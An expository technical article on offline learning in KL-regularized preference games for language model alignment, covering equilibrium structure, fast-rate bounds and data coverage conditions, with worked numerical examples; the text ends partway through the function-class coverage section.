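# How KL regularization toward a reference policy changes sample complexity in offline preference games

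## Preference games and the KL-regularized equilibrium

In a preference game, two players each pick a response to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is how much more often people prefer its response to the other's. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers use it to model a late stage of language model training, in which a developer collects people's preferences between pairs of responses and adjusts the model accordingly. A policy, such as a language model, assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average.

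In the offline version, the learner has a fixed set of $n$ comparisons and cannot collect more, so it cannot learn what the data don't cover.

Developers seldom want the policy that simply wins this game. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to describe how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty changes which policy the learner is looking for, and it also seems to change how much data the learner needs. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove in *Beyond Pessimism* that the error in the penalized game can fall like $1/n$, where earlier work had $1/\sqrt{n}$. The improvement could arise because the penalty protects the learner against responses that the data hardly cover, or because it replaces a hard target with an easier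 one. Distinguishing these explanations requires exact definitions of the game, the penalty and the error.

### Preferences without a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on comparisons, begins with a reward model $R$ that gives each response a number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Preferences therefore follow the order of the rewards, so if $a$ usually beats $b$ and $b$ usually beats $c$, then $a$ must usually beat $c$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a decisive disadvantage, since real feedback may well contain cycles.

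Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with three people and three responses. The first person ranks them $y_3, y_1, y_2$ from best to worst, the second $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the third $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Two of the three people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, so no reward function can reproduce all three majorities.

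Fitting a single score to such a population can make the optimal policy change abruptly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, there are three groups of people, each with one strong preference and otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, the policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry reward always plays $y_1$. If it is slightly larger, that policy always plays $y_2$. The equilibrium of the preference game changes only slightly. When the first group makes up a share $1/3-\epsilon$ of the population and the others split the rest evenly, the equilibrium plays $y_3$ with probability equal to that share and divides the remaining probability equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Munos and colleagues value this because, in their view, it respects a divided population.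 For a statistician, the smoothness matters more because a target that jumps when the data shift slightly is hard to estimate. Not every preference game has this smoothness, though. With only two responses, the equilibrium jumps from one to the other when the majority preference flips.

It is less clear how often real preferences cycle. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter base and the same comparisons. On the reasoning part of a public benchmark, the pairwise model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 87.8%. On the other three parts, the two were within two points of each other. Munos and colleagues found a smaller difference on summaries, with a peak accuracy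 of about 0.78 for the pairwise model and 0.76 for the reward model. A pairwise model reads both responses at once, so it may do better for reasons unrelated to cycles. These results support using pairwise models, but they are only weak evidence that the preferences of human majorities cycle.

The preference game does without the score altogether. Write $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ on prompt $x$, and let the payoff be

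$$g(x,a,b) = 2P(a \succ b \mid x) - 1 .$$

The payoff $g(x,a,b)$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. A response that wins 80% of the time has payoff $0.6$, and an even contest has payoff $0$. Swapping the responses flips the sign, $g(x,a,b)=-g(x,b,a)$. The proofs rely heavily on this property, called antisymmetry. The payoff of one policy against another is the average of $g$ over prompts and the two policies' responses.

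An unregularized equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, when the payoffs include no KL penalty. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the payoff is antisymmetric, the game's value is zero, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

### The penalized game

Munos and colleagues introduced the version with a KL penalty for two reasons. A preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. The developer may also want to stay close to a policy known to be safe. Ye and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the solution random, like a language model's output, whereas an unpenalized optimum may put all its weight on one response.

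With $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the objective is

$$J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1,\,b\sim\pi_2}\,g(x,a,b)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;+\;\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}$. Player 1 wants $J$ large and Player 2 wants it small. The second penalty therefore carries a plus sign: it hurts Player 2 just as the first one hurts Player 1. The divergence is zero only for the reference itself, and it is infinite for a policy that uses a response to which the reference gives probability zero. Neither player can leave the set of responses that the reference is able to produce.

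The number $\eta$ is the inverse strength of the penalty. A small $\eta$ keeps both players close to the reference policy, and as $\eta$ grows the game approaches the original, unregularized one. Notation varies across papers. Munos and colleagues write the penalty weight as $\tau$ and use the win probability $P$ itself as the payoff. Differences in $P$ are half as large as differences in $g$, so their $\tau$ equals $1/(2\eta)$. The same conversion applies to $\beta$ in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) and to $\lambda$ in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Ye and colleagues write $\eta$ but use $P$ as the payoff, so their $\eta$ is twice the one here. Munos and colleagues tried several penalties in their summarization experiments and settled on $\tau=0.008$. This is a weak penalty, equivalent to $\eta=62.5$, and at that value a factor of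 $\eta^3$ or $e^{2\eta}$ in a theorem is very large.

A best response to $\pi_2$ is a policy that maximizes $J$ over $\pi_1$, and a best response to $\pi_1$ minimizes $J$ over $\pi_2$. With a dagger in place of the player who best-responds, the two values are

$$J(g,\dagger,\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1}J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2),\qquad J(g,\pi_1,\dagger)=\min_{\pi_2}J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

A regularized equilibrium is a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other. To measure how far a pair falls short of that, Zhang and colleagues use the regularized duality gap,

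$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=J(g^\star,\dagger,\pi_2)-J(g^\star,\pi_1,\dagger),$$

where $g^\star$ is the true payoff. This is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. It is never negative, since the maximum is at least $J(g^\star,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and the minimum at most that, and it is zero exactly at the equilibrium. The unregularized duality gap is the same difference with the KL terms left out, and the two can be far apart for the same pair of policies.

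Ye and colleagues evaluate only one player, measuring how far the learned policy's value against its toughest opponent falls below the equilibrium value. In a symmetric game, if this shortfall is at most $\epsilon$ and both players adopt the policy, the regularized duality gap is at most $2\epsilon$, so results in the two conventions differ by a factor of two.

The penalized game differs from reward maximization even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues show this with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose rewards are $0$, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. They allow only policies that play $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$, a hard constraint in place of the soft penalty. The policy with the highest average reward then mixes $y_1$ and $y_2$ in proportion two to one, but $y_3$ beats that mixture with probability $50/99$. The mixture's average reward comes entirely from $y_2$'s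 high reward, which counts for less when the payoff is the probability of winning. Ye and colleagues point out that the difference vanishes if the payoff is instead the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Under Bradley–Terry this equals $R(a)-R(b)$, so the game splits into two separate problems in which each player maximizes a penalized reward.

### The form of a best response

Fix a prompt and an opponent $\pi_2$, and let $h(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_2}\,g(x,a,b)$ be the expected payoff of response $a$. The opponent's own penalty is a constant from Player 1's side, so Player 1 maximizes

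$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a)-\frac1\eta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\pi(a)=1 .$$

At the optimum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ equals one common constant $c$, the multiplier of the constraint:

$$h(a)-\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+1\Big)=c .$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta h(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\,e^{\eta h(a')} .$$

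This is the Gibbs, or softmax, form. The best response gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of $\eta$ times its expected payoff. Player 2's best response has the same form because, by antisymmetry, minimizing $g$ is the same as maximizing Player 2's own payoff.

From here a bound follows in two lines. Since $h(a)$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the factor $e^{\eta h(a)}$ lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$. The normalizer $Z$ is a weighted average of such factors and lies in the same range. Hence

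$$e^{-2\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\;\le\;e^{2\eta}$$

for every response $a$ that the reference can produce. The bound holds for the best response to any opponent, and so for the regularized equilibrium. It also holds for the equilibrium of a game with an estimated payoff, as long as the estimate stays in $[-1,1]$, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for that case. The number of possible responses does not enter, which is welcome when the responses are whole texts. At $\eta=1$, a text that the reference would write once in a million tries appears at most about seven times in a million under the equilibrium policy. This is why a dataset that covers the reference also says something about the equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance. At the $\eta=62.5$ of the summarization experiments, however, $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{54}$, and the bound no longer restricts anything.

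The KL penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. The payoff is linear in each player's policy and the penalty is strictly convex, so $J$ is strictly concave in $\pi_1$ and strictly convex in $\pi_2$. An equilibrium therefore exists by a minimax theorem for such functions, and each policy has exactly one best response. Suppose $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $(\pi_1',\pi_2')$ are both equilibria. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another gives an equilibrium, so $(\pi_1',\pi_2)$ is also an equilibrium. Then $\pi_1$ and $\pi_1'$ are both best responses to $\pi_2$, so they must be equal. The same argument shows that $\pi_2 = \pi_2'$.

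Munos and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing the gradients of the two players' objectives at two candidate pairs. The payoff terms cancel because whatever one player wins the other loses, leaving minus $\tau$ times a sum of four KL divergences between the candidates. If both candidates are equilibria, the players' optimality conditions can hold only if these divergences are all zero, so the candidates must coincide. The proof of the fast rate uses a similar cancellation.

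Since the game is symmetric, swapping the two policies of an equilibrium gives another equilibrium. There is only one, so both players use the same policy $\pi^\star$, and it satisfies

$$\pi^\star(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi^\star}\,g(x,a,b)\big).$$

Here $\pi^\star$ appears on both sides, and in general one has to solve the equation numerically. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the solution as the quantal response equilibrium, which economists introduced in the 1990s to model players who choose better actions more often but not always. Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium may not be unique. For example, if all responses tie, every policy is an equilibrium of the unregularized game, but the regularized game has only one, the reference policy.

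### An example with two responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, $a$ and $b$. People prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $0.8$, so the payoff of $a$ against $b$ is $v=0.6$. The reference policy plays the worse response, $b$, with probability $0.9$ and $a$ with probability $0.1$.

Suppose the opponent plays $a$ with probability $q$. Playing $a$ earns $0$ against $a$ and $v$ against $b$, or $v(1-q)$ on average. Playing $b$ earns $-v$ against $a$ and $0$ against $b$, or $-vq$ on average. The difference is $v(1-q)+vq=v$, whatever $q$ is. The opponent drops out, the best response to everyone is the same policy, and the Gibbs form gives the equilibrium at once:

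$$\frac{\pi^\star(a)}{\pi^\star(b)}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.6\,\eta}.$$

| $\eta$ | Equilibrium probability of $a$ | Ratio to the reference | Bound $e^{2\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 22,026 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 | about 485 million |

With a strong penalty, the equilibrium policy still gives the worse answer most of the time. It plays $a$ more than half the time only when $\eta$ is above about $3.7$. This target differs from the unregularized equilibrium, which always plays $a$. The last column shows how loose the general bound $e^{2\eta}$ can be, because the bound doesn't depend on the reference probability. A response with reference probability $0.1$ can become at most ten times as likely.

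The two duality gaps also differ here. Suppose both players use the reference policy and $\eta=5$. Without penalties, each could gain $0.54$ by switching to $a$, so the unregularized gap is $1.08$. With penalties for moving away from the reference, each can gain at most about $0.154$, so the regularized gap is about $0.31$ and the same pair of policies looks much closer to equilibrium.

Two responses cannot form a cycle. The opponent also drops out, so this example has no strategic element and isolates the effect of the penalty.

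### Learning the payoff from a fixed dataset

Ye and colleagues describe their paper as the first attempt at a theory of learning in this penalized game, both offline and online. Munos and colleagues had assumed that the preference function was known and studied how to compute the equilibrium, but an offline learner has to estimate that function first.

Zhang and colleagues assume a dataset of $n$ independent records $(x_i,a_i,b_i,p_i)$. The prompt $x_i$ comes from $\rho$, the two responses come from a behavior policy, which need not be the reference, and the outcome $p_i$ is the true payoff $g^\star(x_i,a_i,b_i)$ plus sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Win-or-loss labels fit this model. If a win for $a_i$ scores $+1$ and a loss scores $-1$, the average score is $2P-1$, and the noise is sub-Gaussian because the score has only two possible values.

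The learner also starts with a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate payoff functions. The theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true payoff $g^\star$ is one of the candidates. It takes $\mathcal G$ to be finite as well, but that is a convenience, and standard measures of complexity can replace the count. Realizability is the substantive assumption. If no candidate is right, more data will not drive the error to zero. The estimate is the candidate with the smallest squared error on the data,

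$$\hat g\in\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(x_i,a_i,b_i)-p_i\big)^2 .$$

Why is this estimate good? Because $g^\star$ is itself a candidate, $\hat g$ fits the data at least as well as the truth does. Expanding the squares turns that into

$$\sum_i(\hat g-g^\star)^2\;\le\;2\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,(\hat g-g^\star),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in record $i$. The left side is quadratic in the discrepancy between estimate and truth, and the right side is linear. Noise averages out, and a tail bound over all $|\mathcal G|$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the right side is at most half the left side plus $4\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)$. So the total squared discrepancy over the whole dataset is at most $8\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)$, however large $n$ is. A second step, Bernstein's inequality, carries this over from the observed pairs to fresh pairs from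 the same source:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g-g^\star)^2\big]\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Ye and colleagues fit by maximum likelihood instead and obtain a bound of the same kind for the squared discrepancy on the data.

The squared error of the estimated payoff thus falls like $1/n$, and the error itself like $1/\sqrt n$. In the example, the estimate of $v$ from $n$ comparisons of $a$ with $b$ has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt n$, which is $0.08$ after a hundred comparisons and $0.04$ after four hundred. This calculation doesn't involve any penalty on the policies, so the difference between a fast rate and a slow one must arise later, in how the error in the estimated payoff affects the policy and its duality gap.

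On that later step the two papers part ways. Ye and colleagues replace the estimate by a deliberately low one (pessimism) and bound their one-sided gap by a constant times $\sqrt{C\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient, a number for how well the data represent the policies that matter. Zhang and colleagues solve the game with $\hat g$ as if it were the truth, which makes theirs a plug-in estimator, and bound the regularized duality gap by a constant times

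$$\frac{(\eta+\eta^3)\,C\,\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n},$$

with a slightly different definition of $C$.

Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons at the slow rate and about $1/\epsilon$ at the fast rate. Ignoring constants, an error of $0.01$ takes 10,000 comparisons at the slow rate and 100 at the fast rate. Halving the error quadruples the data needed at the slow rate and doubles it at the fast rate.

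But the constants contain $\eta$. If every other factor is set to one, the fast bound at $\eta=10$ is $1010/n$, which drops below $1/\sqrt n$ only after about a million comparisons. At $\eta=62.5$, this takes about 60 billion. The proven advantage is therefore limited to strong or moderate penalties. Because these are upper bounds and the actual error may be much smaller than either, they don't show which method does better on a given dataset.

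The regularized duality gap falls faster than the error in the policy. Take the example at $\eta=5$ and suppose the learner overestimates $v$ by one standard error. After 100 comparisons it estimates $v=0.68$ and plays $a$ with probability $0.77$, compared with $0.69$ at equilibrium. After 400 it estimates $v=0.64$ and plays $a$ with probability $0.73$. Four times the data cut the policy error roughly in half, which is the slow rate, but cut the regularized duality gap to about a quarter, from about $0.0061$ to about $0.0016$. These figures assume that every comparison is between $a$ and $b$. If the behavior policy had drawn both responses independently from the reference, only 18% of the comparisons would have been between $a$ and $b$.

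## What the comparison data must cover

Both error bounds contain a coverage coefficient $C$, because the learner fits the payoff on one distribution of response pairs and then uses it on another. Write $\mu(a,b|x)$ for the probability that the behavior policy produces the responses $a$ and $b$ on prompt $x$. Least squares makes the squared error $(\hat g-g^\star)^2$ small on average over pairs drawn from $\mu$, but the duality gap depends on the error over pairs that the players themselves would produce. If they use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a density ratio connects the two averages. For each prompt,

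$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1,\,b\sim\pi_2}\big[(\hat g-g^\star)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_1(a|x)\,\pi_2(b|x)}{\mu(a,b|x)}\,(\hat g-g^\star)^2\Big].$$

If the ratio never exceeds $C$, the average squared error under the players' policies is at most $C$ times the average in the data. If the players use a pair that the behavior policy never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. Each coverage condition requires the ratio to be bounded for a different set of policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$.

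### Coverage as a density ratio

Single-policy coverage concerns only the equilibrium pair, in which both players use $\pi^\star$:

$$C_{\text{single}}=\max_{x,a,b}\frac{\pi^\star(a|x)\,\pi^\star(b|x)}{\mu(a,b|x)} .$$

The name comes from problems with one player, where the data need only cover the best policy, provided the learner is pessimistic about everything else. Without that coverage, learning can fail even with one player. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example with three actions, where the data contain only the first action, which always has reward 0. One of the other two is good, but nothing in the data indicates which. Any policy plays at least one of those two at most half the time, so it loses at least $1/2$ if that one is good.

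All-policy coverage is the opposite extreme, since the ratio has to stay bounded for every $\pi_1$ and every $\pi_2$. A policy can put all its weight on one response, so the coefficient is simply

$$C_{\text{all}}=\max_{x,a,b}\frac{1}{\mu(a,b|x)} .$$

With $K$ possible responses there are $K^2$ ordered pairs, and at least one of them has probability $1/K^2$ or less. The coefficient is therefore at least $K^2$, which is a million when there are a thousand responses.

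Under unilateral coverage, one player deviates freely while the other plays the equilibrium policy. The worst deviation again puts all its weight on one response, which leaves

$$C_{\text{uni}}=\max_{x,a,b}\frac{\max\{\pi^\star(a|x),\,\pi^\star(b|x)\}}{\mu(a,b|x)} .$$

This coefficient can be much smaller than $K^2$. Suppose every comparison pairs a response from the equilibrium policy with one chosen uniformly at random, in either order with equal probability. Then $\mu(a,b|x)$ is at least $\pi^\star(b|x)/(2K)$, and likewise for $a$, so the coefficient is at most $2K$. For a thousand responses, this bound is 2,000, while $K^2$ is a million. However, collecting such data requires knowing the equilibrium policy.

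Reference-anchored coverage puts the reference policy where the equilibrium policy was:

$$C_{\text{ref}}=\max_{x,a,b}\frac{\max\{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)\}}{\mu(a,b|x)} .$$

Chen and Zhang (2026) proposed this condition in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* for games with any number of players in which one common function approximately tracks what each player gains by deviating. The condition also makes sense for two-player preference games.

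### Why the equilibrium pair is not enough

Cui and Du (2022) showed in *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* that single-policy coverage is not enough in games. Their counterexample is a pair of games whose payoff matrices differ in one entry. Each entry is the payoff to Player 1, which Player 2 wants to minimize.

| | Player 2 plays $b_1$ | Player 2 plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
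| Player 1 plays $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays $a_2$ | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

In Game 1, $b_1$ is better for Player 2 whatever Player 1 does, and Player 1's best reply is $a_1$, so the only equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. In Game 2, $a_2$ is better for Player 1 whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2's best reply is $b_2$, so the only equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$.

Now suppose the data is split equally among $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, and never includes $(a_2,b_1)$. In both games, the equilibrium pair makes up a third of the data, so $C_{\text{single}}=3$. But the two games produce the same data, so the learner has to give the same answer in both.

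That answer has an unregularized duality gap of at least $0.25$ in one of the games, no matter how much data the learner has. Suppose the learner has Player 1 play $a_2$ with probability $p$ and Player 2 play $b_2$ with probability $q$. In Game 1, Player 1 could secure at least $0.25+0.25q$ by switching to $a_1$, and Player 2 could hold the payoff to $0.25-0.25p$ by switching to $b_1$, so the gap is at least $(p+q)/4$. In Game 2, Player 1 could earn $1-0.25q$ with $a_2$, and Player 2 could hold the payoff to $0.5+0.25p$ or less with $b_2$, so the gap is at least $1/2-(p+q)/4$. These two lower bounds add up to $1/2$, so at least one of them is $0.25$ or more.

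The missing pair $(a_2,b_1)$ is Player 1's deviation from the equilibrium of Game 1 and Player 2's deviation from the equilibrium of Game 2. Verifying that $(a_1,b_1)$ is an equilibrium requires knowing that Player 1 would not gain by moving to $a_2$, which takes data on a pair that is not played at equilibrium. In a one-player problem, the learner can avoid an action that lacks data, but in a game the opponent may still use it.

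Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in general to find the equilibrium. Their pessimistic algorithm finds it under unilateral coverage, at the slow rate. They allow for other minimal conditions that are neither weaker nor stronger than unilateral coverage.

Their payoffs are also not antisymmetric, so neither game is a preference game. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives two preference games in which the reference policy, which also collects the data, covers an equilibrium policy up to a small constant factor. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected unregularized duality gap is at least $1/8$ in one of the two games.

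A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data policy writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and never writes $y_3$, and people are indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_2$. In one game, $y_3$ always beats $y_2$ but loses to $y_1$ three times out of four, so $y_1$ is an equilibrium policy. The other game swaps the roles of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The data policy covers both equilibrium policies, each with a ratio of only 2. Let the learned policy play $y_3$ with probability $t$. An opponent who knows the game can earn $t/2$ by playing the response that usually beats $y_3$. An opponent who plays $y_3$ earns $(1-t)/4$ on average over the two games, and so at least that much in one of them. The larger of $t/2$ and $(1-t)/4$ is always at least $1/6$, so every policy loses by at least $1/6$ to some opponent in one of the games.

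*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also gives a condition that it calls much weaker than unilateral coverage. Some nearly best reply to the learned policy must stay close to the reference, as measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages squared density ratios. This need not contradict Cui and Du, because the condition depends on the payoffs as well as the data. A deviation missing from the data does no harm if a well-covered one is nearly as good. But nobody can check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true payoffs and the policy that the algorithm eventually returns.

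### Necessity under a KL penalty

These impossibility results all concern the unregularized equilibrium. With a KL penalty toward the data policy, the example with $y_3$ no longer shows impossibility. The reference policy gives $y_3$ probability zero, so neither player may use it, and the remaining responses tie. The regularized equilibrium is therefore the reference policy, which a learner could return without using any data.

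There is a more general reason why the argument doesn't carry over directly. Cui and Du count a pair as covered if it has positive probability in the data. The regularized equilibrium has the Gibbs form, so it gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce. Data that cover the regularized equilibrium in this sense therefore cover every pair the players are allowed to use, and single-policy and unilateral coverage can differ only in the sizes of their coefficients.

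Even with regularization, missing data can make it impossible to learn the equilibrium. If we add a penalty with $\eta=5$ to Cui and Du's two games and let the reference play each action half the time, Player 1's equilibrium probability of $a_2$ is about $0.28$ in Game 1 and $0.88$ in Game 2. A learner with no data on $(a_2,b_1)$ still can't tell the games apart. Since the regularized duality gap is zero only at the equilibrium, the learner must make an error in at least one game that more data on the other action pairs can't remove. Some coverage is therefore necessary, but it is harder to determine whether the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to $C_{\text{uni}}$.

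Unilateral coverage is sufficient for the fast rate in regularized games, but the papers on these games do not establish whether it is also necessary. Zhang and colleagues state that it is necessary and cite Cui and Du. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the minimal condition in the worst case, also citing Cui and Du. Neither paper appears to prove a lower bound for games with a KL penalty. Such a proof would have to show how the necessary amount of data depends on $\eta$ as well as on coverage.

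### Replacing the equilibrium by the reference

Chen and Zhang object that unilateral coverage is circular, because checking whether the data are good enough to find the equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. They call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". In games with several players, the condition may not even be well defined, because there can be several equilibria. A two-player game with a KL penalty has only one, so the objection there is only that the equilibrium is unknown.

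The reference policy, by contrast, is fixed before training begins, so one can compute its probabilities and compare them with the data. Chen and Zhang therefore argue that the reference-anchored coefficient can be estimated. In a second paper, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), they add that anchoring lets the algorithm do without pessimistic corrections. Zhang and colleagues also avoid pessimism under ordinary unilateral coverage, so that benefit comes from the penalty and not from the new coverage condition.

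It would be easy to conclude that reference-anchored coverage is a weaker requirement. For two players, a short calculation shows otherwise. Let one player deviate to any policy $\pi$ while the other plays the equilibrium. The density ratio factors into

$$\frac{\pi(a|x)\,\pi^\star(b|x)}{\mu(a,b|x)}=\frac{\pi(a|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}{\mu(a,b|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi^\star(b|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)} .$$

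The last fraction lies between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$, by the bound on the Gibbs form. Hence

$$e^{-2\eta}\,C_{\text{ref}}\;\le\;C_{\text{uni}}\;\le\;e^{2\eta}\,C_{\text{ref}} .$$

Each condition implies the other, with a coefficient at most $e^{2\eta}$ times larger. Chen and Zhang use payoffs between 0 and 1, which span a range half as wide, so the factor becomes $e^{\eta}$. In the two-player case, their error bound contains this factor multiplied by the reference-anchored coefficient.

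The reference-anchored condition is easier to check, but relying on it introduces a factor of $e^{2\eta}$. This factor is about 7 at $\eta=1$, which may be acceptable for a condition that one can verify, but about 22,000 at $\eta=5$. The bound of Zhang and colleagues grows only like $\eta+\eta^3$ for a given $C_{\text{uni}}$, so it is a much better guarantee if the data cover the equilibrium well. But if one knows only $C_{\text{ref}}$, bounding $C_{\text{uni}}$ reintroduces the exponential factor.

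Knowing the reference also helps with data collection. Pairing equilibrium responses with uniformly random ones was impossible in practice, but pairing reference responses with uniformly random ones is feasible if the possible responses can be listed. This design guarantees a reference-anchored coefficient of at most $2K$, even if the reference almost never produces some responses. The guarantee is useful for small sets of responses but doesn't help much with language models, where $K$ counts every possible text.

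### Long responses and rare responses

Chen and Zhang suggest that the reference could be the behavior policy that generated the data. That seems the most favorable case, and it makes the coefficient easy to compute. If both responses in a comparison come independently from the reference, then $\mu(a,b|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)$. The opponent's probability cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi(a|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}=\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{\min_{x,a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} .$$

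The minimum runs over the responses that the reference policy can produce. The coefficient is one over the probability of the rarest response, because a deviating player can play that response every time. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability one in ten, has probability $10^{-100}$, and the rarest possible text is far rarer than that. The coefficient is therefore at least $10^{100}$, even though the data come from the reference policy itself.

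Coverage is hard to estimate from data. We can compute the reference policy's probability for any given response, but the coverage coefficient depends on the worst-covered response, which no dataset of realistic size contains. If the data came from an unknown policy, a finite sample can't even distinguish a very rare pair from an impossible one.

In the regularized game, the data don't need to cover arbitrary deviations, because a best-response policy is never more than $e^{2\eta}$ times as likely as the reference to produce any given response. The fast rate can be proved by considering only deviations close to the reference.

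Ye and colleagues had already examined in 2024 whether good coverage was plausible for language models. They considered using Gemma-7B-it, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to produce training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and found an average KL divergence of $456.4$ between the two models on 15,000 prompts. The KL divergence is an average of log density ratios, so the largest log ratio is at least as large as the average. With natural logarithms, some responses are therefore at least $e^{456}$ (about $10^{198}$) times as likely under one model as under the other. Log ratios add up across tokens, so two models that differ only moderately at each token can differ this much on a long response. They also cite an earlier report of average density ratios above $e^{25}$ between a model during RLHF training and the model it started from.

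They concluded that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and that a learner is unlikely to find the optimal policy from a fixed dataset. They turned to online learning, in which the learner can request comparisons of its own new responses. Their online method beat their offline baseline in 78% of head-to-head comparisons. That result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the online method also refitted its preference model over three rounds and chose the best of several sampled responses.

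The Gemma figure is strong evidence against density-ratio coverage when another model supplies the data. It is weaker evidence about the coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorem, which is not a density ratio, because a learner doesn't need to have seen a particular text if it can generalize to it from similar ones.

### Coverage that depends on the function class

The candidate payoff functions in $\mathcal G$ may be unable to differ much on one pair without also differing on pairs in the data. The $D^2$ divergence, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, measures how far they can:

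$$D^2_{\mathcal G}\big((x,a,b);\mu\big)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal G}\frac{\big(g(x,a,b)-h(x,a,b)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\rho,\,(a',b')\sim\mu}\big[\big(g(x',a',b')-h(x',a',b')\big)^2\big]} .$$

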